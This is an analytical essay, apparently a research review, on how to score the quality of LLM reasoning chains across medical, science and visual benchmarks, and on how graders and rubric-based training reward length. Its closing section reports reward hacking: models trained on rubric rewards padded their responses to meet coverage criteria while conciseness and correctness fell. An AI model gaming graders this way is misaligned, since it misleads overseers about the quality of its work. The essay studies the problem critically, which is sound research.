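Even so, the longer text may contain more false statements. In the case of the man with extremely fragile skin, the average error rates for treatment planning would give an expected 0.27 false steps among the five effective steps in the answer text and 0.33 among the eight in the thinking text.

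Both texts come from DeepSeek-R1, so model size and training can't explain the difference in their scores. But the model wrote the answer text as a summary after it had finished thinking. The comparison shows what a summary leaves out. It doesn't show what would happen if the model thought less, because it would then have less to summarize and might do worse than the answer text does here.

The steps may also differ in length, since only the answer had to use numbered paragraphs. That could affect efficiency and factuality, but not completeness.

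Lenient matching by GPT-4o probably explains part of the gain in completeness, but not all of it. To produce the whole gain, GPT-4o would have had to wrongly credit the thinking text with about one reference step in eight, on top of any such errors for the answer text. The human reviewers disagreed with one completeness verdict in ten, and some of those disagreements may have been about steps that GPT-4o overlooked rather than wrongly credited.

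If the thinking text covers everything that the answer text covers, about one in seven of the reference steps that DeepSeek-R1 worked through were missing from its answer. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, calls completeness "a persistent bottleneck", cites scores of 70% to 80%, and infers that models often omit essential steps. Those figures match MedR-Bench's results for answers written with the full record. For DeepSeek-R1, more than half of the completeness shortfall in diagnosis disappears when the judge reads the thinking text, so much of the problem is that the answer leaves out steps the model had worked through.

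### Why coverage rises more and more slowly

A simple model shows why extra steps add less and less to completeness. Suppose each effective step has the same chance q of covering any given reference step, independently of the other steps. After E effective steps, the chance that a reference step is still missing is (1 − q)^E, so:

- Expected completeness = 1 − (1 − q)^E

Suppose there are six reference steps and each effective step has a 15% chance (q) of covering any given one. An effective step then covers about one reference step on average, but often one that the chain has already covered. Expected completeness therefore rises more slowly as the chain gets longer, from 68% after 7 effective steps to 90% after 14 and 97% after 21.

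Efficiency is likely to fall as a chain of reasoning gets longer. Once the chain contains most of what is worth saying about a case, a larger share of any further text will repeat what is already there.

Under this model, DeepSeek-R1 would need 56% more effective steps to get from 78.3% to 90.8%. The treatment case has eight effective steps against five, or 60% more. One case can't confirm the model, but it suggests that the gain is about what we'd expect from the extra text.

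In practice, some reference steps are harder to cover than others, which makes the returns diminish faster. Suppose q is 28% for half of the reference steps and 2% for the other half, which keeps the average at 15%. Expected completeness is then 52% after 7 steps and only 62% after 14, because the chain soon covers nearly all the easy steps and further steps rarely cover the hard ones.

Some steps have a q of zero because the model lacks the information. DeepSeek-R1's thinking text closed 58% of the gap between the answer's completeness and 100% in the oracle setting, but only 28% in the 1-turn setting.

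### Science and mathematics

*THINK-Bench* allows a similar comparison outside medicine. It has 1,375 questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics, with an average of 9.7 key steps each. Its recall corresponds to completeness, and its precision is the share of steps in the reasoning chain that match a key step. Several steps can match the same key step, so repeating a key step doesn't lower precision.

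Its efficiency score, unlike MedR-Bench's, counts tokens. It is the share of reasoning tokens that come before the first correct answer, or zero if the chain never reaches one. This measures how soon a model stops after it has the answer, not how directly it gets there. A chain that reaches the answer after 5,000 tokens and then stops scores nearly 100%, while one that reaches it after 200 tokens and uses another 200 to check it scores 50%.

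Four small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 had a recall of only 47% to 64%, although they wrote about 2,700 to 3,700 tokens per question. The other seven models all reached at least 80%:

| | Mean tokens | Recall | Precision | Token efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 943 | 81.3% | 86.3% | 49.6% |
| Grok-3-mini-beta | 1,891 | 81.6% | 86.5% | 61.7% |
| GLM-Z1-Air | 3,679 | 80.2% | 83.2% | 47.4% |
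| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,795 | 80.8% | 88.3% | 49.0% |
| Ernie-X1-Turbo | 4,692 | 82.0% | 88.7% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4,969 | 85.8% | 87.0% | 46.1% |
| QwQ-Plus | 5,738 | 80.4% | 85.1% | 44.6% |

Overall, the longer chains covered hardly any more of the key steps. QwQ-Plus wrote six times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had slightly lower recall. Claude may have had an advantage, because the key steps come from solutions it wrote and it also judged the matches. But Grok-3-mini-beta had no such advantage, and it matched Claude's recall with a third of QwQ-Plus's tokens. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between length and recall is only 0.1. The correlation between length and precision is 0.2, so there is no sign that longer chains are less accurate.

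The correlation between length and recall varies by subject, however, from about 0.9 in mathematics to 0.2 in physics and −0.1 in chemistry. In mathematics, the two tersest models had the lowest recall (72% for Grok-3-mini-beta and 77% for Claude), and the two wordiest had the highest (81% for QwQ-Plus and 84% for Qwen3). In chemistry, Grok-3-mini-beta scored more than 6 points higher than QwQ-Plus. Short mathematical solutions may skip algebra that the reference lists as separate steps, whereas a chemistry question may depend more on knowing the right fact. Seven models are too few to be sure that the subjects differ, but a correlation of 0.9 would rarely arise by chance.

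Comparing questions instead of models would be misleading, because hard questions lead to both longer chains and more mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,058 tokens on easy questions, covering 89% of the key steps with 96% precision. On difficult questions it averaged 5,540 tokens, covering 73% of the key steps with 81% precision. These figures don't show that the extra text lowered the scores. Any study that simply correlates length with quality across questions has the same problem.

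### Questions about images

In *MME-CoT*, Jiang and colleagues compare QVQ-72B with Qwen2-VL-72B, the model it was built from. QVQ had further training in reasoning and writes longer chains. It covered more (recall was 50.5%, compared with 44.2% for the original model), and its steps were slightly more accurate (precision was 80.2%, compared with 77.3%).

Relevance, the benchmark's measure of useful steps, fell from 92.9 to 83.7. A step is relevant if most of its content helps to solve the problem. The drop looks larger than it is, because the published score stretches the top fifth of the scale:

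- Published relevance = (share of relevant steps − 0.8) / 0.2

Reversing the formula shows that 98.6% of Qwen2-VL-72B's steps were relevant, compared with 96.7% of QVQ's. Most of the decline came from descriptions of parts of the image that were irrelevant to the question. The relevant share of image descriptions fell from 97.2% to 92.8%, while that of logical inferences fell only from 99.7% to 99.0%.

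QVQ shows the same pattern as DeepSeek-R1's two texts, with higher completeness, somewhat lower efficiency and no loss of accuracy in the steps. But QVQ's training changed more than the length of its reasoning, so it may cover more because it reasons better, and the extra length may be a side effect.

Jiang and colleagues also conclude that long chains don't necessarily cover the key steps. The long-chain models QVQ and Virgo-72B answered slightly more reasoning questions correctly than GPT-4o but had lower recall (50.5% and 49.2%, compared with 51.2%). This evidence is weak, because gaps of one or two points on 837 questions could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o also drafted many of the solutions behind the key steps and judged the matches, which may have favored its own chains. Still, the comparison shows that long chains gave these two models no advantage in coverage over a strong model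 that writes less.

Some of the extra length comes from reflection, in which the model reconsiders its work. Jiang and colleagues count a reflection as valid if it correctly identifies a mistake or confirms a conclusion with a new insight. Only about 60% of QVQ's and Virgo's reflections were valid. In 200 of QVQ's responses, the most common failure was replacing one wrong conclusion with another. In other cases the model proposed a new approach and never carried it out, repeated itself, or abandoned a correct conclusion for a false one. Abandoning correct conclusions can lower factuality, but QVQ's higher precision suggests that this doesn't happen often enough to outweigh the benefits of longer reasoning. *THINK-Bench* uses nearly the same definition but found that about 90% of reflections were valid for most of the large models. The two benchmarks use different judges, questions and models,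 so either figure may depend as much on the test as on the quality of the reflections.

### Newer models and longer documents

The five models in MedR-Bench date from November 2024 to January 2025, and current models may well score higher on all three measures. The contrast between DeepSeek-R1's two texts is more likely than the scores to hold for newer models, because any summary must omit something.

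*MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, up to GPT-5.2, on a related task. Each of 17 systems searched the literature and wrote a guideline chapter on each of 50 kinds of tumor. GPT-4.1 then split the chapters into single claims and compared them with the 5,133 claims on the same subjects in the World Health Organization's classification of tumors. The share of reference claims that a chapter covers corresponds to completeness, but the chapters are finished documents, not chains of thought.

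One worked example can't show what additional claims contribute to coverage, because nobody compared GPT-4.1's chapter with a shorter one by the same model. The chapter, on a rare tumor of fatty tissue, yielded 76 claims, while the reference has 56. Liu and colleagues comment that greater volume doesn't automatically bring higher coverage, and GPT-4.1 covered only 30% of the reference claims across the benchmark. But the chapter was shorter than the reference, at 9,016 characters against 10,105, so the larger number of claims may just mean that the extraction step cut the text into smaller pieces.

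A better test is to switch a model's thinking on and off. With thinking on, Claude Sonnet 4's coverage of the reference claims fell from 34.2% to 31.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 31.9% to 30.5%. The share of linked claims supported by their cited sources also fell, from 48.8% to 43.8% for Claude and from 66.9% to 61.1% for Gemini. Each system wrote only one chapter per tumor, so the small drops in coverage could be due to chance. Still, longer thinking showed no sign of making the finished text more complete or better supported. This is consistent with the results for DeepSeek-R1, where completeness improved in the thinking text but not in the answer.

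Coverage also varied widely with the subject, averaging 60% across all systems for sections that define the tumor and 21% for sections on how the disease develops. Unevenness like this makes the returns from added length diminish quickly, because a longer chapter can restate the definition in several ways without explaining more of the mechanism.

Extra searching seemed to improve coverage more than extra thinking did. Six of the seven agents that search and read in many rounds covered 41% to 45% of the reference claims, but the seventh, Tongyi DeepResearch, covered only 19%. The ten models with ordinary search tools covered 28% to 35%. These systems also differ in their underlying models, so searching may not explain the whole gap.

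## Why accuracy alone hides these differences

Efficiency, factuality and completeness can all change while the share of correct answers stays the same. The argument against reporting accuracy alone has three premises:

1. Models with the same accuracy can differ widely in their reasoning.
2. Those differences matter to people who pay for the reasoning, read it or rely on it.
3. Accuracy can't reveal the differences, however many questions a benchmark has.

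If all three premises are true, a benchmark that reports only accuracy leaves out information its users need. The second premise is the most disputable, because it depends on what people use the reasoning for.

### Equal accuracy, different reasoning

Three of the models that Qiu and colleagues tested on MedR-Bench were almost equally accurate in the oracle setting, where they had every test result. The table gives percentages, with 95% confidence intervals for accuracy.

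| | Accuracy | Efficiency | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 85.06 (82.80–87.32) | 71.20 | 84.02 | 79.97 |
| Baichuan-M1 | 84.43 (82.13–86.73) | 92.80 | 96.84 | 75.11 |
| o3-mini | 83.91 (81.58–86.24) | 94.33 | 94.94 | 75.42 |

QwQ diagnosed 11 more of the 957 cases correctly than o3-mini, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but o3-mini's efficiency score was 23 points higher. In a chain of 20 steps, about six of QwQ's steps would add nothing, compared with one of o3-mini's. Some of this gap arises because the judge scored QwQ's search and explanation as one text, though QwQ's users also receive them that way.

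Baichuan-M1 and o3-mini are within two points of each other on all four measures. Models with equal accuracy can therefore also reason similarly, and the first premise is only that their reasoning can differ.

Pathak and colleagues studied the question more broadly with their Filtered Reasoning Score. Nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters wrote 16 chains for every problem on six benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to graduate science. The researchers estimated a model's confidence in a chain as the average probability of its least likely 10% of tokens. They pooled each model's chains on a benchmark and kept the most confident 10%, because many systems generate several responses and pick the one in which the model is most confident. The filtered score is the judge model's average rating of 50 chains from that group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

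On individual benchmarks, 34 pairs of models were within 5 points of each other in accuracy, and 28 of these were further apart on the filtered score. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because pairs chosen for a small gap on one measure will usually have a larger gap on any other, even if that measure is random numbers with a similar spread.

The averages for four of the models are more informative. The two R1 models are small ones trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

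| | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy, most confident 10% | Reasoning score, most confident 10% | Reasoning score, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 64.5 | 68.1 | 73.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9 | 79.3 | 69.7 | 77.4 |
| R1-7B | 68.2 | 77.1 | 88.5 | 77.1 |
| R1-1.5B | 42.9 | 70.2 | 79.9 | 63.1 |

Pathak and colleagues emphasize how much the rankings change. Qwen2.5-7B falls from first of nine by accuracy to seventh by filtered score, and R1-1.5B rises from eighth to second. However, the accuracy ranking uses a single attempt at each problem, while the filtered score uses only the most confident chains. When accuracy is also measured on those chains, R1-1.5B ranks third and Qwen2.5-7B sixth, so most of the reversal disappears.

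On its most confident chains, Phi-4-Reasoning was slightly more accurate than R1-7B but scored 19 points lower for reasoning. One problem is to find how many pages Frank reads per day if a 249-page book takes him three days. Phi-4-Reasoning correctly calculates 249/3 = 83, then repeats for about 8,600 characters that it will produce its answer. The judge gave this chain 5 out of 5 for factuality and 1 out of 5 for utility. The repetition also explains the high confidence, since repeated words are easy to predict.

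Without the filter, Phi-4-Reasoning and R1-7B have nearly the same reasoning score. R1-7B and Qwen2.5-Math both have an accuracy of exactly 63.6% on a set of mathematics problems, but R1-7B leads by 16.5 points on the filtered score and trails by 4.7 points on the unfiltered one. The gaps in filtered scores therefore reflect the chains that a confidence-based system would select, not the models' typical reasoning.

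To test whether such a system would benefit from selecting the most confident chain, Pathak and colleagues compared each model's most confident chain with a random one. Across 54 combinations of model and benchmark, the filtered score correlated at 0.49 with the gain in reasoning quality, while accuracy correlated at −0.13, indistinguishable from zero. The filtered score has an advantage in this comparison because it also measures the quality of confident chains. The filtered score's correlation fell to 0.37 when a judge from another company rated the gain.

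Accuracy also separates models poorly when their scores approach 100%. In *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026), a study of visual reasoning in Turkish, Gemini 3 Pro solved all the puzzles in one set and Qwen3-VL-Flash solved 89%. A judge model scored them 54 points apart on conciseness and clarity.

### Who is affected by the differences

People who pay by the token care about length. On the CogniLoad puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro used more than twice as many tokens as o4-mini for nearly the same accuracy. People who read the reasoning lose time on wasted steps, and people who rely on it can be misled by false steps. In the oracle setting, an average of 16% of the effective steps in QwQ's chains were false, compared with 3% in Baichuan-M1's.

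Zhou and colleagues point out that a model may reach the correct diagnosis from what it learned in training, without citing guidelines or considering the alternatives. These omissions leave a doctor with less to check.

The harm from an omission may also depend on the task. A diagnosis can often be correct even when the reasoning skips a step, because several findings may point to the same disease. Omissions seem riskier in a treatment plan, which may be wrong if the reasoning leaves out an allergy or a drug interaction.

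The MedR-Bench results support the claim about diagnosis. In the oracle setting, o3-mini missed 24.6% of the reference steps on average and got 16.1% of the diagnoses wrong. Even if it had missed every reference step in the cases it got wrong, it would still have missed about 10% of the steps on average in the cases it got right. In the 1-turn setting, where it had fewer test results, the same calculation gives at least 22%.

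The claim about treatment is an interpretation. Qiu and colleagues measured a large drop in accuracy, from an average of 86% for diagnosis with all test results to 27% for treatment. Average completeness fell much less, from 78% to 72%. One explanation is that a few omissions are enough to ruin a plan, but the comparison between models doesn't support it:

| Treatment planning | Completeness | Accuracy |
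|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 77.7% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.9% | 25.7% |
| o3-mini | 70.6% | 27.0% |
| Baichuan-M1 | 70.2% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.1% | 30.5% |

The models with the most complete reasoning had the fewest correct plans. The rank correlation is −0.9, but with five models, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 12. Differences between the models could also hide a benefit of completeness within each model. A better test would compare the completeness of correct and incorrect plans by the same model. Qiu and colleagues published the responses, so other researchers could do this.

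The low accuracy may have other causes. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diagnosis with all the test results resembles the multiple-choice medical questions that developers have long optimized for, while treatment planning does not. Many diseases also have several reasonable treatments. The judge looks up information about the treatment before comparing a plan with the published one, but it may still reject a good alternative.

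*First, do NOHARM* (2025) provides stronger evidence that omissions are dangerous. It is a benchmark of clinical consultations for which 29 physicians rated possible actions as beneficial or harmful. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that the AI systems tested on it made recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and that more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. But these omissions are actions missing from the advice, not steps missing from the reasoning. A model could consider an allergy test in its reasoning and still fail to recommend it.

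### Why more questions don't help

Accuracy depends only on final answers. DeepSeek-R1's thinking text and answer text lead to the same answer in every case, so they would have the same accuracy however many cases were tested, even though the thinking text covers 12 to 13 points more of the reference.

Adding cases only makes the estimate of accuracy more precise. The 95% interval for an accuracy of 85% extends about 2.3 points on either side with 957 cases, and would extend 0.23 points with 95,700. The larger test would probably settle whether QwQ is more accurate than o3-mini, but the accuracy scores still wouldn't show that QwQ's share of wasted steps is five times o3-mini's.

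Accuracy may hide differences in efficiency more than differences in completeness. *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026) scored reasoning chains from a small R1 model, all of which had reached the correct answer. The average score was 3.99 for completeness, 3.66 for relevance and 2.99 for clarity. The paper's explanation is that a model usually has to include the necessary steps to reach the right answer, but it can get there in a disorganized way.

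The third premise is weaker if the benchmark changes the questions instead of adding more of the same kind. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered the share of correct answers from 62% to 49%, but the models' explanations stayed as coherent as before. The drop in accuracy exposed a weakness that a coherence score would have missed.

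An examiner can turn a reasoning step into a separate question, such as "Which finding rules out anemia?" Accuracy on such questions would reveal some gaps in a model's knowledge but not padding in its reasoning, because a model can repeat itself without changing its answers.

### The objection that only outcomes count

Reasoning scores are only a substitute for outcomes, so they are unnecessary when the outcomes are known. In medicine, likewise, a patient with the right diagnosis gains nothing from a tidy explanation of it. Doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without a good account of how it works, and patients were right to accept it because it worked.

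A benchmark comes with known answers, but a doctor using the model doesn't yet know whether its diagnosis is right. If accuracy is 85%, about one diagnosis in seven is wrong, and the doctor has to work out which. To do that, the doctor can check the reasoning for errors. High accuracy can make errors harder to catch because, as *First, do NOHARM* notes, people who trust an automated system are more likely to accept its errors without noticing them.

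This reply assumes that reading the reasoning helps people catch errors. Neither accuracy nor the three reasoning scores measure whether it does, and a fluent explanation might instead persuade a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis. The best test would be to give some doctors the answer with its reasoning and others the answer alone, and compare how many errors each group catches.

The objection holds when nobody reads the reasoning. If a program uses a model to sort a million scanned forms and saves just the labels, only accuracy and cost matter. The number of tokens is worth reporting because it affects cost, but the share of effective steps isn't.

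### Do reasoning scores predict correct answers?

Several reasoning scores predict accuracy badly, although they should predict it if good reasoning leads to good answers. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found no consistent correlation between accuracy and a score for whether each action in a chain has a clear purpose. In most of Liu and colleagues' tests, chains with wrong answers were at most slightly less efficient than chains with right ones. A critic could conclude that these scores measure writing style.

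The most detailed evidence comes from Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 chains from 15 open models on six benchmarks, half of them with images. GPT-4o recorded whether each chain showed any of nine behaviors, such as self-correction. For each behavior, the researchers calculated a quantity they call lift:

- Lift = (accuracy of chains with the behavior) − (accuracy of chains without it)

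Harder questions may lead to both more hesitation and more errors, so another test compared chains that answered the same question. Two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to think at length and one ordinary, wrote eight chains for each of 250 mathematics problems. The table gives differences in accuracy, in percentage points, for text-only questions.

| | All chains | Same question, thinking version | Same question, ordinary version |
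|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Testing of hypotheses | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expression of uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

Training a model to think makes the last three behaviors much more common but barely affects the first, which has by far the highest lift. A reasoning chain can therefore look more careful without being more likely to reach a correct answer.

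The figures for well-matched confidence are probably too high, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labeled the chains. A judge model with access to the correct answer is more likely to label the reasoning behind a wrong answer overconfident. Comparing chains on the same question doesn't remove this bias. Other judge models agreed moderately to well with GPT-4o on this label (kappa 0.56 to 0.81), but if they were also given the answers, they could have the same bias.

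None of the nine behaviors corresponds exactly to efficiency, factuality or completeness. The closest to factuality is using facts and methods appropriate to the subject, which was among the three behaviors with the highest lift. Skipping necessary steps should lower completeness, but it did not obviously lower accuracy on a set of logic questions. The ordinary models skipped steps in 34% of their chains and the thinking models in 20%, yet the ordinary models were more accurate (58% compared with 54%).

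Some scores predict correctness well. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that chains with correct answers met 74% of the suggested items in a rubric, while those with wrong answers met 25%. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the share of true claims in a chain correlated at 0.58 with the share of its reasoning that supported the solution. On one type of puzzle, failed chains were less than half as efficient as successful ones. Harder problems could account for part of these differences, but whether reasoning scores predict correctness depends on the score and the task.

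The scores can also be useful even if they predict accuracy weakly, because a score that predicted it perfectly would add no information. The first premise already implies that a response can be accurate and still score poorly on its reasoning. Frank's page count, for example, is correct, but the 8,600 characters after it are useless to a reader. The objection does rule out using the scores to pick a model in the hope of getting more correct answers, since accuracy can be measured directly.

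Showing that the scores differ from accuracy doesn't answer the objection that they measure style, since a worthless score could also differ from accuracy. Pathak and colleagues found fairly strong agreement between the judge and people who rated the same reasoning chains without seeing its verdicts, which is some evidence against the objection.

### Reasoning that didn't produce the answer

A model's answer may be fixed before it writes a justification. Scoring the justification would then be a poor way to find out how the model reached its answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite experiments in which models often gave the same answer after researchers shortened their reasoning or inserted errors into it.

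They reply that researchers should measure faithfulness and try to improve it, not give up on written reasoning. Accuracy does not help with this problem. *RFEval* (2026) inserted reasoning that argued for a wrong answer and checked whether the models followed it. A model that followed it was faithful even though its answer was wrong. After controlling for differences between models and tasks, *RFEval* detected no relationship between accuracy and faithfulness.

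Where the reasoning came from doesn't matter to people who use only the text itself. A mathematical proof is valid even if its author guessed the theorem first, and a doctor can compare a stated reason with the patient's record whether or not the model used that reason. The three scores can therefore measure how good a text is as an explanation, but they are a poor basis for predicting what the model will do in the next case.

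### The objection that accuracy is harder to dispute

Anyone can check that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. A verdict that a step is "redundant" depends on the judge model, its prompt and how the text was divided, so a company that disliked its efficiency score could look for a more favorable judge.

This is the strongest objection in mathematics and other fields where a program can verify the answer. Nwadike and colleagues largely accept it. They recommend checking the reasoning mechanically wherever possible, such as by verifying the arithmetic, and treat a judge model's rubric scores as weaker evidence.

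Accuracy scores can also be unreliable. Nwadike and colleagues cite audits that found wrong answers in the answer keys of well-known benchmarks, and correcting these errors sometimes changed which model ranked highest. Accuracy can also mislead if the test questions were in a model's training data and it reproduces memorized answers.

In medicine, accuracy often depends on a judge model too. In MedR-Bench, human reviewers disagreed with GPT-4o's judgment of whether a treatment plan matched the published one more often than they disagreed with any of its three reasoning scores. The agreement rates aren't fully comparable, but they suggest that accuracy in treatment planning is no more certain than the reasoning scores.

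Reasoning scores can also be more consistent than accuracy. When Pathak and colleagues changed how they prompted the models and sampled responses, the rankings by reasoning score correlated with one another at 0.72 on average, compared with 0.49 for the rankings by accuracy. With only 25 problems, accuracy varied by about 9 points and the reasoning score by less than 4. But a judge that always favored one writing style would also give consistent scores, so consistency alone doesn't show that the scores are right.

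## How graders and training reward or punish length

A long chain of thought can outscore a short one for two reasons. The rubric may give points for content that only a long text is likely to include, or the judge model may give long texts higher scores even when nothing in the rubric justifies it. A better rubric removes the first incentive to pad, but the judge's bias toward length needs a separate correction.

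### The incentive in the rubric

An additive rubric gives w points for each listed item that appears in the text and never deducts any. If thyroid antibodies have probability p of being on the list, mentioning them has an expected gain of pw. This gain is positive however small p is, so the exhaustive answer is always the safe one. MedR-Bench's completeness score is additive in this sense.

Now suppose the rubric also deducts c points for each unnecessary item. Mentioning antibodies pays only if pw is greater than (1 − p)c, so the rule becomes:

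- Mention an item if p > c / (w + c)

If the reward and the deduction are equal, the model should mention a point only if it is more likely than not to matter. If the deduction is three times the reward, the threshold rises to 75%. The higher threshold discourages guessing, but it also excludes a drug interaction that has a 60% chance of being relevant. A rubric for medicine would need a much larger reward, w, for such items.

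### Two judge prompts applied to the same chains

*REFACT* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about long documents and to quote only the facts they need. The judge, GPT-5.4, scores factuality, completeness, structure, control of hallucination (unsupported claims) and coherence from 1 to 5. Its prompt penalizes unnecessary text and describes the ideal chain as "MINIMAL AND SUFFICIENT". The completeness score depends on including every step needed to derive the answer, and extra facts never raise it.

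The other prompt comes from *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026), a paper on early exit, which means stopping a model before it finishes reasoning. The judge, also a version of GPT-5.4, scores completeness, coherence, conciseness and justification from 10 to 100. It isn't given the correct answer or the name of the method that produced the chain.

Jin and colleagues print two reasoning chains that can be used to compare the rubrics. Both address the question of which body of water is near the birthplace of the footballer George Mills. The correct answer is the River Thames. The short chain, from their trained model, quotes the facts that Mills was born in Deptford and that Deptford is on the south bank of the Thames. It also mentions a smaller river, the Ravensbourne, but dismisses it. The long chain, from the same model before training, finds the same two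 facts, then rereads the passages, brings up the Ravensbourne and Deptford Creek, and answers Deptford Creek.

To isolate the effect of length, suppose the long chain had gone through the same doubts but returned to the Thames. The scores below are based on the wording of the rubrics, not on a judge model's output.

| | Short chain | Exhaustive chain |
|---|---|---|
| **Additive rubric** | | |
| Points for Deptford, its position on the Thames, and the answer | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
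| The same, with a point for Deptford Creek | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| **REFACT prompt** | | |
| Completeness | 5 | 5 |
| Factuality | 4 or 5 | 3 at most |
| Control of hallucination | 4 or 5 | 3 at most |
| Structure | 4 or 5 | About 3 |
| Coherence | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| **Early-exit prompt** | | |
| Completeness | High | High |
| Conciseness | High | Low |

The additive rubric never scores the short chain higher. The REFACT prompt favors it strongly, because irrelevant facts lower the factuality and hallucination scores even when they are true, and lower the structure score if they distract from the argument. This makes the factuality score hard to interpret, since a 3 could mean that the chain contains false claims or irrelevant true ones. The early-exit prompt's scores are easier to interpret, because most of the penalty for padding falls on a single score.

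Min, Vaccarino and colleagues applied their prompt to 896 questions in three combinations of model and benchmark. Their early-exit method, PUMA, detects reasoning steps that repeat the previous one. It stops the model if trial answers at these points have high confidence and agree with each other. The table compares PUMA with full reasoning chains and with a prompt that sets a word limit.

| | Full chain | PUMA | Word limit |
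|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 67.6 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| Coherence | 41.5 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Conciseness | 15.7 | 40.2 | 30.5 |
| Justification | 51.8 | 54.8 | 54.5 |

PUMA loses 2.8 points of completeness and gains 24.5 points of conciseness. An additive rubric would show only the loss. The conciseness score depends on more than length. In the same three tests, the word limit saved 31% to 56% of the tokens and PUMA saved 4% to 29%, yet PUMA's chains scored higher. This is partly because PUMA's token total includes trial answers that the judge never saw. The judge may also be penalizing repetition more than length, as the prompt was designed to make it do. In 100 pairs of chains, a human annotator's choice of the better explanation matched the judge's scores 85% of the time.

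### Judges that prefer length without a reason

Researchers noticed length bias in comparisons of chatbot answers before long reasoning chains became common. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early work. In 2023, Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers of similar quality. Shen and colleagues found the same tendency in reward models, which score responses during training. The early test closest to reasoning chains was GSM8K-Zero, a 2024 set of problems whose answers are already stated in the question. Models wrote needless calculations anyway, and GPT-4 often preferred a long wrong answer to a short correct one.

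AlpacaEval, which ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a reference model, was vulnerable to the bias toward longer answers. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference partly from length, then calculated each model's win rate with the length term removed. The corrected rankings were harder to manipulate by making answers longer and agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers. Hu and colleagues found that longer answers won mainly because they contained more information, so a preference for length isn't always a bias. They proposed comparing answers of similar length.

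*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests separately whether judges prefer a response expanded with filler and whether they recognize the better response when the shorter one is missing content. Three of the five judges preferred the filler, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. The same three picked the more complete response in 88% to 100% of the other pairs, so they could recognize missing content but also favored length. Claude slightly disfavored filler (−0.12) and picked the complete response 96% of the time.

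A specific rubric seems to reduce graders' bias toward longer answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), one family of writers used about 230 characters per answer and another about 520, but their average scores were almost equal (0.875 and 0.868). Among answers to the same question, longer ones did tend to score higher, with median correlations between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74 across six judges. The paper's explanation is that covering more of the rubric makes an answer longer, and the judges reward the coverage. However, there were only six sets of answers, so a small bonus for length could have offset slightly worse content in the longer ones.

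Other results also suggest that rubric grading has little length bias. In *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a test of image captions, the correlation between length and score was −0.08 for one model and 0.17 for another. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a correlation of 0.47 between essay length and Llama-3.1-70B's scores, compared with 0.71 for human graders on the same essays. Neither test used reasoning chains, which can be much longer and more repetitive. A detailed rubric may stop a judge from rewarding filler, but if the rubric is additive, the judge still has to give credit for every extra item in the response that the rubric lists.

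### Adjusting medical scores for length

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades answers in health conversations against criteria written by physicians. Its successor, HealthBench Professional, includes an estimate of how scores change when models write more or less. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a similar estimate to correct scores for length. Two models answered the same cases under three prompts that led to different response lengths, and the results gave a slope for score against length. The correction lowers the scores of responses longer than a reference length and raises those of shorter ones. A response with a safety-critical error keeps its score of zero however short it is.

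For standardized cases, the reference length is 1,151 characters, the median for ten models. It reflects how much models usually write rather than how much a case needs, so a response to a complicated case can lose points for a necessary explanation. The correction also removes any benefit of the extra text. If longer responses usually add useful warnings, the slope includes the value of those warnings, and a response that omits them gets some of the lost points back. Borisov and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the characters beyond the shortest sufficient answer. That works for questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?", but physicians may not agree on the shortest sufficient answer to a clinical case.

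### When coverage becomes the reward

These incentives matter more in training, because a model that gets points for coverage can learn to produce it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training with rubric rewards, and from 2,067 to 3,444 in a separate run on HealthBench. Longer responses met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length was almost unrelated to whether responses met criteria that require something to be absent. The paper does not treat these correlations as proof that the criteria caused the growth.

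*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports quality results from what appears to be the same experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. Criteria of the first type carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and the share of them that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Completeness improved by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. A judge using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

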